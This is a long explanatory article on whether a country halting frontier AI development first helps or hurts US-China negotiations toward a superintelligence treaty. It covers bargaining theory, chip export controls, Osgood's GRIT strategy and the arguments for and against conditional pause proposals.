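# Whether unilateral AI restraint strengthens or weakens bargaining for a treaty

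## What halting first means and what is being bargained over

Unilateral AI restraint is a limit that a country places on its own AI development without a matching commitment from other countries. It is part of a wider debate over superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically or strategically important domains. Some researchers and campaigners fear that people would lose control of such systems and want governments to stop anyone from building them. Their plans usually aim for an international treaty, because a halt in one country leaves developers elsewhere free to continue.

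The disagreement is over what should come before the treaty. Some plans begin with national measures that one country adopts before an agreement exists. Critics say that a country that halts first gives away what it could have traded for a halt by others. Supporters expect the halt to earn trust and show that stopping is workable. A third camp favours conditional restraint, a limit that takes effect or stays in effect only if named other countries accept a matching one.

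The argument mostly concerns the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, and it has reached national politics. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The US broadcaster VOA, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, quoted her as saying that this "can't wait until 2027". In the remarks VOA quoted, she did not make this conditional on China doing the same.

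### The forms restraint can take

Restraint of this kind applies to frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time. Companies make these models in training runs, which use thousands of specialised chips to process enormous quantities of data over weeks or months. A government can restrict the training runs, the chips, or the release of the finished model. A company's voluntary decision to stop a run is a separate matter, because no state backs it.

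A full halt forbids the training of anything more capable than what already exists and has no end date. A country gives up more under a full halt than under any other form of restraint. Developers lose the income they expected from the next models, investors are left with data centres built for work that has become illegal, and the armed forces go without whatever the new systems would have offered them. If rivals carry on, the country's lead also shrinks every month. A legislature can repeal a halt quickly, but the industry recovers more slowly if researchers have taken other jobs, some of them abroad, and the chips have aged. If the government keeps the teams together and the data centres running existing models, training could restart within weeks.

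A cap lets work continue below a limit. Regulators can set the limit in computing power, by counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act already uses such a count, 10^25 operations, though only to decide which models carry extra duties. A fixed cap on computing power loosens over time, since better methods get more ability out of the same number of operations. Regulators could instead cap capability, for instance by forbidding systems that can carry out AI research without people. A capability cap targets the danger more directly, but it depends on tests that detect the ability reliably, and a developer may learn that a model has crossed the limit only after building it. Either kind of cap is less disruptive than a full halt because business below the limit continues. Either is also easy to reverse, as a rival will notice, because the regulator can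 raise the limit while the staff and chips are still in place.

A country that adopts a time-limited pause can estimate in advance how much of its lead it will lose. Suppose a leader is twelve months ahead and pauses for four. If the rival keeps its old pace, the leader is still about eight months ahead when work resumes, though the rival may speed up by copying what the leader has already published. The pause lapses unless someone renews it, so a rival that dislikes negotiating can wait for it to end.

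A country that offers to restrain itself only if others do the same gives up almost nothing while they decline. A government might announce that it will stop training above a given size on the day that China, or the United States, accepts the same limit and admits inspectors. Until then it can withdraw the offer freely. Once others have accepted, withdrawing would release them as well. A country could also stop at once and resume if nobody has followed by a set date. This is still conditional restraint, but until that date the country gives up as much as it would in a pause.

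### Five terms from bargaining theory

Arguments about halting first use a few ideas from the study of negotiation, and an invented example shows how they fit together. Anna and Marek each run a bakery in the same village, and both open on Sundays. Each would rather take the day off, provided the other closes too. The table shows what a week is worth to each of them in pounds, counting both rest and takings.

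| | Anna | Marek |
|---|---|---|
| Both open on Sundays | 130 | 100 |
| Both close | 150 | 150 |
| Only Marek opens | 90 | 170 |
| Only Anna opens | 200 | 60 |

An **outside option** is what a party gets if talks fail. In this case both shops would stay open, so Anna's outside option is 130 and Marek's is 100. Hers is higher because her shop has the better position.

The **bargaining surplus** is what the parties gain together from a deal, compared with no deal. Closing on Sundays is worth 300 to the pair and staying open is worth 230, so the surplus is 70. If they split it evenly, each gets their outside option plus 35, so Anna ends with 165 and Marek with 135. Marek has to pay her 15 a week to reach that split, perhaps by passing on an order from the school. Anna gets the better terms because she has less to lose if they fail to agree.

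A **bargaining chip** is a programme or advantage that a party keeps or builds partly to trade it away. Anna might start a Sunday delivery round that loses her 10 a week and takes 20 a week from Marek. Without a deal, Anna would now make 120 a week and Marek 80. The surplus from a deal grows to 100, and an even split gives Anna 170 and Marek 130. Anna gets 5 a week more than she would have without the round, even though she means to scrap it. But if the talks collapse, she is stuck with a round that loses money.

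A **credible commitment** is a promise that others believe because breaking it would be impossible or would leave whoever made it worse off. Both bakers need one, because each is tempted to reopen quietly once the other has closed. Anna, for example, could raise her week from 150 to 200. If she rents her shop to a flower seller every Sunday for a year, with a heavy penalty for cancelling, Marek has reason to believe she will stay closed.

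A **costly signal** is an act that reveals intentions because a party with other intentions would be unlikely to accept the loss it involves. Marek may suspect that Anna wants him to close so that she can take his customers. Suppose she closes alone for three Sundays, losing 40 each time. If he would notice cheating within a week, it would bring her only 70, less than the 120 she gave up, so the closure is good evidence that she wants the deal. If he would take months to notice, cheating could earn back the 120, and the closure would be weak evidence.

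For governments, the outside option is a continued AI race, and the surplus is the danger and expense they would avoid together by ending it. They don't agree on how much either is worth, which makes bargaining much harder for them than for the bakers. A government that expects to win the race safely, for example, sees little to gain from a deal.

### Better terms and a likelier treaty

People who argue about halting first often conflate two questions. One is whether restraint improves the terms the restrained country gets, such as how much computing power each side may keep, who inspects whom, and what else the sides exchange. The other is whether restraint makes any treaty more likely. Restraint can make a treaty more likely while worsening that country's terms, or the reverse.

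Suppose Anna permanently closes on Sundays before any talks. Marek, open alone, now has 170 without a deal, and she has 90. The surplus falls from 70 to 40. An even split gives her 110 where she could have had 165, and she would have to pay him to close. Marek also has less to gain from an agreement, so he may not bother to negotiate. But if he had refused to talk only because he suspected a trap, her closure removes that obstacle, and Anna gets a bad deal instead of no deal. If she instead closes for three Sundays and can then reopen, she gives Marek the same kind of evidence and keeps her outside option unchanged.

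States face a complication that the village does not. A treaty that freezes AI at its current level favours whoever leads, an effect known as lock-in. A leader that keeps advancing may gain leverage over the treaty's details, but its rival may then refuse to sign because signing would make second place permanent. A leader that gives up part of its lead may get a less favourable treaty that the rival will accept. However, a rival that has caught up may no longer see a need for a treaty.

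How much weight to give each question depends on what one fears. Someone who expects superintelligence to endanger everybody, whoever builds it, should accept poor terms for a better chance of a treaty that works. For someone who mainly worries that a hostile state will dominate the technology, a treaty on poor terms could be worse than none. Two people can therefore agree on how China would respond to an American halt and still disagree about whether to halt.

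### The state of the talks in December 2026

No treaty limits the development of frontier AI, but the United States and China have a new forum for discussing it. Their governments held a dialogue on AI in May 2024, then had no direct engagement on AI safety for two years, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to resume the dialogue when Trump visited China in May 2026, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials met in September, alongside trade consultations, and had "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

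Days later, at a summit in Washington, the presidents agreed on a continuing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two governments described the results in similar terms, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for AI, and announced that both sides would use it. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it remained unclear which incidents would call for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, which cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, describes a possible use. If AI agents from one country broke into the other's infrastructure, the first country's government would need some way to show that it had not ordered an attack. The channel would help manage accidents of that kind,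 but it does not restrain either country's AI development.

On 29 September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic signed a separate White House accord with Trump, which the Associated Press described that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and no foreign government is party to it, so it is neither a national halt nor a step in a treaty negotiation.

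Expectations for November were modest. On the 10th Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, set out his aims in a speech covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve talks, but called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

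The presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting. According to China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), they agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the two countries. The account's only mention of AI is Xi's remark that they should coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The APEC leaders adopted a statement called the Shenzhen Outlook and three documents on trade, connectivity and innovation, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary, *APEC Summit* (2026). Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, also issued a joint declaration promising to discuss nuclear risks.

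The most specific result on AI was announced orally. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. His wording shifted between "any military decisions" and "major" operations, which differ greatly in scope. The White House published a fact sheet on the trip that day, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026), but VOA found no mention of the military understanding in any written statement released after the talks. Bessent added that the understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

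Trump's remarks that week are hard to reconcile. Yonhap's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* quotes him telling the APEC leaders that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle SI". A Bloomberg report in Mint, *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, cites a Fox News account from the same day in which he said he and Xi both wanted regulations. Back in Washington on the 20th, he suggested the two countries could set up safeguards together, then said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). In the same report, the economist Cui Fan interpreted the American position as managing risks jointly while Washington keeps its technological advantage.

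The two governments are bargaining over chips and minerals. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, and China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, as The Straits Times noted in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the chip curbs among the threats to the détente. Limits on how far either country may develop AI are not among the items being traded.

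The next round of the AI dialogue was to take place on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China-US AI dialogue gets under way"), an advance report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. That report is the only source for the date. It describes preparations under the two countries' trade consultations and gives no result. The presidents were next expected to meet in December, at the Miami summit of the G20 group of large economies.

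## The view that halting first gives away bargaining power

Those who oppose halting first argue that a government accepts limits only when it expects to do worse without them. A rival has little reason to sign a treaty unless it expects to lose an AI race, in which case a treaty would at least slow the leader down. On this view, the leader's advantage in chips and models gives the rival a reason to negotiate. A leader that halts before talks begin starts to lose that advantage and gets nothing in return.

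Chris McGuire makes the most detailed case for this view in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He is a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Joe Biden. Writing shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he estimated that China was eight months behind the United States in AI. He argues that China believes it can close a gap of that size, so it will refuse any agreement that would stop it from doing so. He cites the 2024 dialogue as evidence. By his account, Washington sent technical experts to describe the risks the two countries share, and Beijing sent diplomats who complained about American export controls on AI chips.

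McGuire considers several ways to change China's position. Washington could relax the controls, let China catch up and hope that it honours an agreement. It could wait for a crisis as frightening as the Cuban missile crisis, after which the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first nuclear agreements within nine months. Or it could tighten the controls and widen the gap, a policy he calls "maximum pressure" and considers the only responsible one. He thinks that if China saw the gap growing and regarded American AI as a threat to its security, it would probably welcome talks that put "even modest constraints" on the United States. He also expects that China would be more likely to keep its word, because better AI would help Washington detect cheating and retaliate. He thinks nobody could verify an agreement today, but he doesn't explain how better models would reveal a hidden training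 run.

In this account, the United States accepts limits on itself in exchange for limits on China. A country that has already halted can't offer that trade, because its rival already has the benefit. People who work on export controls compare the situation with disarmament, where a state that gives up its weapons before a treaty leaves the other side no reason to follow. The comparison fits a permanent halt best. A country that can restart quickly still has something to trade, as long as its rival believes it would restart.

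The rival can also use the halt to catch up. A week before the same summit, *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market R Street Institute, warned that if the United States "volunteers to limit or control its AI firms", other countries could catch up or move ahead. McGuire estimates that an eight-month American halt would use up the whole lead if China kept its pace. China might then win the race without a treaty, so it could demand better terms or stop negotiating.

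Some doubt that China would catch up so quickly. *America First*, in the newsletter mtslive, raises the possibility that the United States could slow down alone, because no other country can produce a frontier model. Chinese developers might also slow down if they had no new American models to copy. Defenders of the leverage view reply that the gap would still narrow, even if more slowly than the current time lag suggests.

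Some who hold this view fear superintelligence more than they fear China, and they worry about what happens if the talks fail. A country with a comfortable lead can stop for some months at the most dangerous point, when its systems are close to outgrowing human control, and use the time for safety work. If it has already lost its lead through an early halt that nobody joined, it reaches that point level with its rival, and neither side can stop without falling behind.

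### How much restraint this view permits

Supporters of the leverage argument disagree about whether any limit is acceptable. The R Street Institute rejects binding limits even in a treaty, and for the talks with China it advised "Talk, But Don't Sign Anything". It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped battleship tonnage until Japan abandoned the system in 1934, leaving the other navies with fleets designed around the limits. It also cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed and then secretly violated on a huge scale.

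Both cases concern treaties that states had already signed, so they are evidence against the agreement itself more than against halting before it. R Street Institute therefore considers the American lead worth keeping for its own sake, since it sees no deal to trade the lead for. Its analysts say that AI has nothing like naval tonnage for inspectors to count. Computing power is the obvious candidate, though an imperfect one.

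Trump has taken a similar position. In September 2026 he dismissed calls to slow AI and said he wanted to keep the American lead, according to The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. The commentator Elliot Leavy (2026) sided with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

The slowdown plan they were attacking came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, who also wants to keep the American lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He said this "does not mean halting model training", and hoped it would gain a year or two "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead". The only step Anthropic committed to take alone was to let outside evaluators work inside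 the company with access like that of employees. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree limits on the pace of development, with governments' help, and democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

Amodei also proposed that the democracies slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, as Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?*, a critical response to the essay. This is why the plan includes chip restrictions. Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Under this rule, every month that the restrictions add to the lead is another month available for safety work. McGuire thinks much tighter controls could extend the lead from eight months to eighteen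 or twenty-four, which would add ten to sixteen months.

The United States could therefore slow down and still widen its lead, provided that the controls slow China more. Persuading China to join is harder. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express says that Amodei described four levels of possible cooperation, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. But the Chinese researchers whose reactions Stan reports complained that Amodei wanted cooperation and containment at once. One of them, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese models, which gives the company a commercial reason to favour the restrictions.

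Amodei has since moved towards legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses Amodei's sequel, which proposes principles for new laws, including mandatory testing and a speed limit to keep AI systems from taking over the work of improving themselves.

Others, reasoning from nuclear weapons, would accept a unilateral cut if it left a deterrent in place. A state with thousands of warheads can scrap some as a gesture of good faith, because a much smaller arsenal still deters an attack. If NATO scrapped all of its warheads, Russia or China could blackmail its members. The AI equivalent of a partial cut would be a pause that uses up only part of a lead, but nobody knows how small a lead can be and still protect the country that holds it. People who welcome unilateral cuts in warheads can therefore consistently oppose a unilateral halt in AI.

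### Chip export controls as something to trade

The chip controls are the main source of American leverage in these arguments. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap. Washington introduced sweeping controls in October 2022, tightened them over the next two years and partly relaxed them late in 2025. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces them to a policy of slowing China's progress. The Biden administration did not design them as an offer in talks about a halt.

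Export controls can give the United States leverage in two ways. Keeping them in place worsens China's position if there is no treaty. Washington could also offer to lift them in exchange for Chinese limits on AI, and only then would they be a bargaining chip in the strict sense. McGuire wants to keep the controls and not trade them away. He says that any dialogue must exclude export controls, and that the United States should not help China build advanced AI, just as it did not help the Soviet Union build nuclear weapons.

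In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei comes closer to proposing a trade. He describes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. Countries that are "less naturally aligned" could join if they met the coalition's standards, so access to chips would be part of the reward for accepting its rules.

Lifting chip controls in exchange for a treaty to halt superintelligence would give China the chips it would need for a breakout, a sudden or secret return to the work the treaty forbids. Washington could safely lift the controls only if inspectors could check how China used the chips. Until then, it might have to offer something else, such as lower tariffs.

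Even some people who worry about superintelligence doubt that the controls are worth keeping. alesziegler, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, questioned whether the partial relaxation was bad for humanity and found the usual arguments against it unconvincing. Critics of the controls argue that the United States already has plenty of leverage over China but that the two countries lack trust. Defenders reply that the controls have already harmed relations with China, and that lifting them now would give up the advantage they created without restoring China's trust.

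### Whether the pressure has worked

The most direct objection is that a decade of economic pressure has produced more workarounds than concessions. Charlie Andrade, a student at the University of Kansas, argues this in China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), using the political scientist William Norris's framework. Norris holds that economic pressure works only if the target needs the relationship more than the country applying the pressure does, has no good substitute for what it loses, and faces a demand small enough to concede. The demand must be small because, in his view, no amount of economic pain will make a state give up an interest it considers existential.

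Andrade finds that American tariffs and export controls met none of these conditions. China supplies about 70 per cent of the world's rare earth minerals and restricted their export in response. China's share of direct US imports fell by eight percentage points between 2017 and 2024, but total US imports kept rising as firms switched to suppliers in Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan. Chinese leaders treated the chip controls as a further reason to become self-sufficient.

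The import figures are weak evidence about AI because they reflect firms avoiding tariffs, and it is much easier to move an assembly line to Vietnam than to replace an advanced chip. Reporting on the AI industry supports the objection better. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, China has continuously narrowed the gap despite the restrictions. Its companies can rent American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. When Trump was willing to sell China Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, Beijing avoided buying it to develop its own industry. If China's leaders don't want the chips that Washington is already willing to sell, an offer to sell more may not win many concessions.

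McGuire replies that the controls have loopholes because Washington allows them, which he calls "a policy choice that can be changed". Chinese firms can buy some American chips legally, rent others through the cloud, smuggle them through third countries or make their own with American equipment. He also argues that the controls have slowed China despite the loopholes, and that in 2026 China would produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms. A narrowing gap between Chinese and American AI doesn't refute him, because it might have closed sooner without the controls.

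It is also hard to judge the controls by the concessions they have produced, since Washington has never offered to lift them in return for limits on Chinese AI. The complaints at the 2024 dialogue suggest China would have valued such an offer. The tighter rules of November 2026 follow McGuire's advice on one loophole, renting chips abroad, but they are too recent to show whether China will bargain over them.

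Better enforcement could remove some of the substitutes that weaken the pressure on China, but it would do less to reduce how much China would have to concede. McGuire expects that China, with little leverage of its own, would settle for modest constraints on the United States. But if the agreement also stopped China from catching up, it would lock China into second place, and according to Norris, economic pressure can't make a government accept that when it considers its technological independence existential.

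The sense of falling behind that McGuire relies on could also provoke China. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that Beijing could move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed American companies were close to building AI that matched human abilities across the board. Its aim would be to act before the American advantage became permanent.

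## The view that halting first builds trust and brings others in

Supporters of halting first think that fear drives the race. In their view, each government builds more powerful AI because it expects the other to do so, and pressure of the kind McGuire recommends strengthens that expectation. The political scientist Mulford Sibley made a similar argument about nuclear weapons. Horowitz's 1960s article *Unilateral Initiatives* quotes his observation that the arms race came about through unilateral steps, not international agreement, as each side answered the other's missiles with more of its own. Sibley asked whether unilateral steps could work as well for peace as they had for war.

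The AI race began without negotiation, and supporters expect a country that halted first to influence its rival in ways that talks alone could not. They think a halt would show that the country's government sincerely fears superintelligence and that a modern economy can stop frontier development without ruin. It would also begin to make stopping a normal thing for governments to do. These effects don't depend on one another. For example, Chinese leaders could believe that an American halt was sincere and still use it to overtake the United States.

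### What has to be true for it to work

Any government can say that it worries about superintelligence while its companies carry on training. Making them stop would be more convincing because it requires a sacrifice. But Beijing would slow down in response only if it is racing mainly out of fear. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, argues that the political effects of a military strategy depend partly on the type of adversary, including its motives for expansion. By the same reasoning, a halt could calm a government that feels threatened but encourage one that wants to dominate.

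Babic and Wong (2026) compare the American and Chinese position to a stag hunt, a game theory problem in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each would rather share the stag, but settles for a rabbit if he doubts that the other will cooperate. In their comparison, the stag represents both preventing mistakes, such as a reckless use of AI in conflicts, and the commercial gains from cooperation. Trust solves a stag hunt because neither hunter wants to cheat a partner he can rely on. The two bakers had a harder problem, because each was tempted to open once the other had closed.

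The effect of an American halt depends largely on whether Chinese leaders think they can control the AI they build. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls the contest between the two countries a "suicide race" in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), because both sides lose if either builds a system that nobody can control. If Chinese leaders agreed, they would have nothing to gain by continuing alone, and an American halt could reassure them. If they expected to keep control, they would see the halt as an opportunity to get ahead.

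Beijing would also have to see that the halt was real. The mtslive newsletter points out that companies could slow the release of new capabilities without slowing their internal work nearly as much. That might suit Washington, since American companies would keep their lead, but it would give China little reason to relax.

To show that a halt is workable, the first country has to get through one in reasonable shape. Supporters point out that a halt on training would let people go on using existing models. Tegmark would also press ahead with "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that help with specific goals, such as designing drugs or driving cars. He expects these to deliver nearly everything people currently want from AI. If he is right, a country that halted could still show the rest of the world rising incomes and better medicine. But the demonstration might take years, and a stock market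 crash in the first months could end it. Even if it succeeded, a rival could accept that a halt is workable and still think it would gain more by carrying on alone.

If governments came to see halting as normal, carrying on alone could become less attractive. Suppose the villagers come to disapprove of Sunday trading and shun a baker who opens while the other closes. Opening alone might then bring Anna 140 a week instead of 200, which is less than the 150 she gets when both close. She would stay closed as long as she expected Marek to. Similarly, a government that ignored a widely accepted ban on superintelligence might lose allies, trade or support at home. Campaigners also argue that people judge what is realistic partly by what others ask for, so politicians who call a halt impossible make one less likely.

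Disapproval can bring other countries in only if the governments that could build superintelligence care about it. Human cloning is an encouraging precedent, because many countries banned it after Dolly the sheep was born, without a comprehensive global treaty. In his May 2025 essay *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Sharpe attributes these bans to near-universal revulsion and notes that the choice was also easier because human beings develop slowly. AI arouses less revulsion and offers much larger commercial and military rewards. A ban might therefore spread quickly among countries with no prospect of building superintelligence without reaching China.

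### Osgood's plan for building trust in small steps

The fullest account of how restraint could show good intentions is a Cold War proposal by the American psychologist Charles Osgood. His *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) set out graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side makes a small concession without waiting for an agreement, invites a response, and makes larger concessions if the other side responds. Osgood called this "an arms race in reverse", according to the American magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987). Common Dreams (2022) proposed GRIT as an alternative to escalation in Ukraine.

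Under GRIT, a government publicly announces each step before taking it and describes it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension. If the United States tried this with AI, the president might announce in January that no American company could carry out a training run above a certain size in March or April, and add that he hoped for limits on both sides. Without the explanation, Beijing might attribute the pause to a shortage of chips. Horowitz's version adds that the government should publicise its plans in the rival's own country if possible. Osgood also wanted to keep the rival from predicting the type, place and time of a step before the announcement, presumably so that it could not discount the step in advance.

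The government then carries out the step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything. It keeps the policy in place for a long time, even if nobody responds at first or a crisis breaks out elsewhere. In the example, the pause would begin in March even if the two countries were quarrelling over minerals. If Washington cancelled it at the first provocation, Beijing would learn only that the United States abandons restraint when something goes wrong.

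Each announcement includes an "explicit invitation to reciprocation in some form", so the rival can choose how to respond. China might respond to the pause by pausing its own training, or by admitting foreign inspectors to a data centre. But the United States would not demand a response. Horowitz argues that a step counts as good faith only if no demand for reciprocal action comes before or after it. A demand would also let Chinese opponents of a deal portray any response as giving in to Washington.

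Osgood wanted the United States to keep its nuclear deterrent and its capacity to resist a conventional attack throughout. He restated the scheme in 1980 with ten criteria that put much more emphasis on protecting the side that goes first, according to Sarah Bidgood, a nonproliferation specialist who credits Presidents John F. Kennedy and George H. W. Bush with using GRIT. A country that paused AI training would likewise have to keep the researchers, chips and cyber defences it needed to resume quickly and protect itself in the meantime.

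The rival's response determines how much risk the government takes in the next step. If China answered the two-month pause with one of its own, Washington might offer a four-month pause. If China did nothing, the next step would be no riskier than the first. Osgood also wanted the steps to vary, so a government could follow a pause with a scientific exchange or a trade concession.

These rules do not support a full halt with no end date. If China kept its pace, a two-month American pause would erase a quarter of the lead that McGuire estimates, and an open-ended halt would eventually erase all of it. A full halt would also leave the United States few larger concessions to offer if China responded well. Horowitz similarly distinguishes unilateral initiatives from unilateral disarmament, in which one side dismantles its forces quickly and completely, whatever its opponent does. He would rule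 out any initiative so extensive that the other side could not reciprocate.

A step small enough to be safe may involve too little sacrifice to convince anyone. In the bakers' case, three closed Sundays proved little if Anna could cheat for months afterwards. GRIT addresses this with a long series of steps, but the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler, whom Bidgood cites, points out that nothing in the scheme ensures that a rival who cooperated on small matters will do so when the stakes and the temptation are higher. China might match several short pauses and still break out when superintelligence seemed within reach.

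Horowitz, though sympathetic to the strategy, also doubted its assumptions about people. The strategy relied on the Soviet Union being willing and able to follow, which advocates often justified by claiming that the two societies were growing more alike. They also expected workers in arms factories to welcome disarmament, even though their jobs depended on the Cold War. An AI halt would face similar resistance from people whose jobs or savings depend on new data centres.

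### Who argues for moving first on AI

*Please Don't Win the AI Race*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes one of the most direct calls for the United States to halt first. It argues that America's lead puts it in the best position to start a global moratorium by "leading with proactive, credible commitments". If Washington could prove that it had no superintelligence in development, the essay argues, China would lose its main reason to race and its reason to launch a preventive strike. The prediction that China "would certainly join" relies on more than trust, however, because the essay presents China with a choice between a moratorium and nuclear war. It also expects that the threat of nuclear retaliation would still be necessary to enforce the moratorium.

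Tegmark wants each country to adopt safety standards for AI "purely out of national self-interest", as countries have done for medicines and aircraft. Developers would have to show that they could control a system before building or selling it. Since nobody can yet do that for AI that matches people at essentially all mental tasks, the standard would work as a pause. He expects Washington and Beijing to adopt such rules separately, because neither wants a company to build something that could overthrow it. They would then have a reason to harmonise their rules and press other countries to follow. Under this argument, neither government has to prove its good intentions, but both must believe that they could not control the technology.

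Some people who want a joint pause would begin by easing the chip controls. They think Washington should avoid hostile acts, especially in AI, if it wants China's trust. They also doubt that China would ever accept a deal that locked in an American lead. China's official history blames technological backwardness for a century of humiliation by foreign powers, and the country has since caught up in one industry after another. They therefore expect its leaders to accept only an equal limit. The more the controls widen the American lead, the more the United States would have to give up under such a limit, and the harder it would be to win approval for the deal at home.

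This is a strong objection to using the controls to obtain a treaty, but easing them would leave China more capable if talks failed. Selling chips also wouldn't count as a step in Osgood's sense unless Washington presented the sale as an invitation to reduce tension. The partial relaxation of late 2025 was a commercial decision, so Beijing's reluctance to buy the chips is weak evidence of how it would respond to such an invitation.

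The writer Sebastian Mallaby also now argues that the controls have failed. He told The Wire China that he supported them in January 2023 because they seemed likely to create a large American lead. According to Financial Radars' *For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China* (2026), he considers the race a dead heat and wants Washington to work with Beijing on safety. The two countries could begin that cooperation without a halt.

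Sharpe's essay, despite its title, does not recommend that one country stop alone. He uses past cases, including the treaties against biological weapons and nuclear weapons in orbit, to show that governments can decline to build something dangerous. But he warns that "Isolated restraint often just means falling behind", citing Japan's attempt at technological isolation under the Tokugawa shoguns. He considers an immediate pause on all frontier development infeasible and not yet warranted. He would rather governments agree now on the warning signs that would trigger a joint pause.

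Many campaigners for a pause complain that their critics attack a unilateral pause, which hardly anyone proposes. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* satirizes this in a dialogue where a supporter keeps proposing an agreement with China and an opponent keeps denouncing a unilateral pause. The supporter finally protests, "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" He quotes the campaign group PauseAI, which is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty", and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of a halt, who writes that the goal is not for one country to "unilaterally cease AI research and fall behind".

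The claim is broadly right about a permanent American halt that continues whatever China does, but too sweeping for shorter or narrower measures. In October, PauseAI (2024) proposed a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then a leading model, and wrote that "Individual countries can and should implement this measure right now". It singled out the United States, but accepted that no country would pause for long unless others joined. Some campaigners go further and think an American pause would make the world safer even if no other country joined, because competitors would have no new frontier research to copy.

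Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez are promoting a bill to ban the construction of new AI computing capacity in the United States, as well as related exports, according to *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a hostile commentary in the Washington Free Beacon. They say the bill would "stop a global race". Companies could still train models in the data centres they already have, and the export ban would put pressure on other countries. Ansari's call for Congress to pause advanced AI is closer to a halt.

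The supporter in Astral Codex Ten's dialogue also quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher who spoke at recent protests for a pause. Krueger wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, and finally the rest of the world. Under this plan, he says, the United States would never pause alone. He focuses on America because he thinks China has shown more interest in slowing down.

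## Conditional restraint and the published plans for halting superintelligence

David Krueger's sequence for a pause, which starts with company leaders, then moves to the United States and China, and then to everyone else, is a form of conditional restraint. Supporters of conditional restraint agree with McGuire that a country should not stop while its rivals carry on. Meanwhile, they want the country to write the rules for a halt, build ways to check compliance, and publicly offer to stop on the day that named others do.

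Each step in Krueger's sequence addresses the fear of stopping alone. A chief executive who halts training alone can expect to lose customers and researchers to competitors. The heads of the five leading companies could instead each promise to stop once all five have promised. The first four to sign would give up almost nothing, and the fifth signature would bind all five at once, so no company would have to stop alone. Washington and Beijing could then make the same kind of promise to each other and together press other countries to join.

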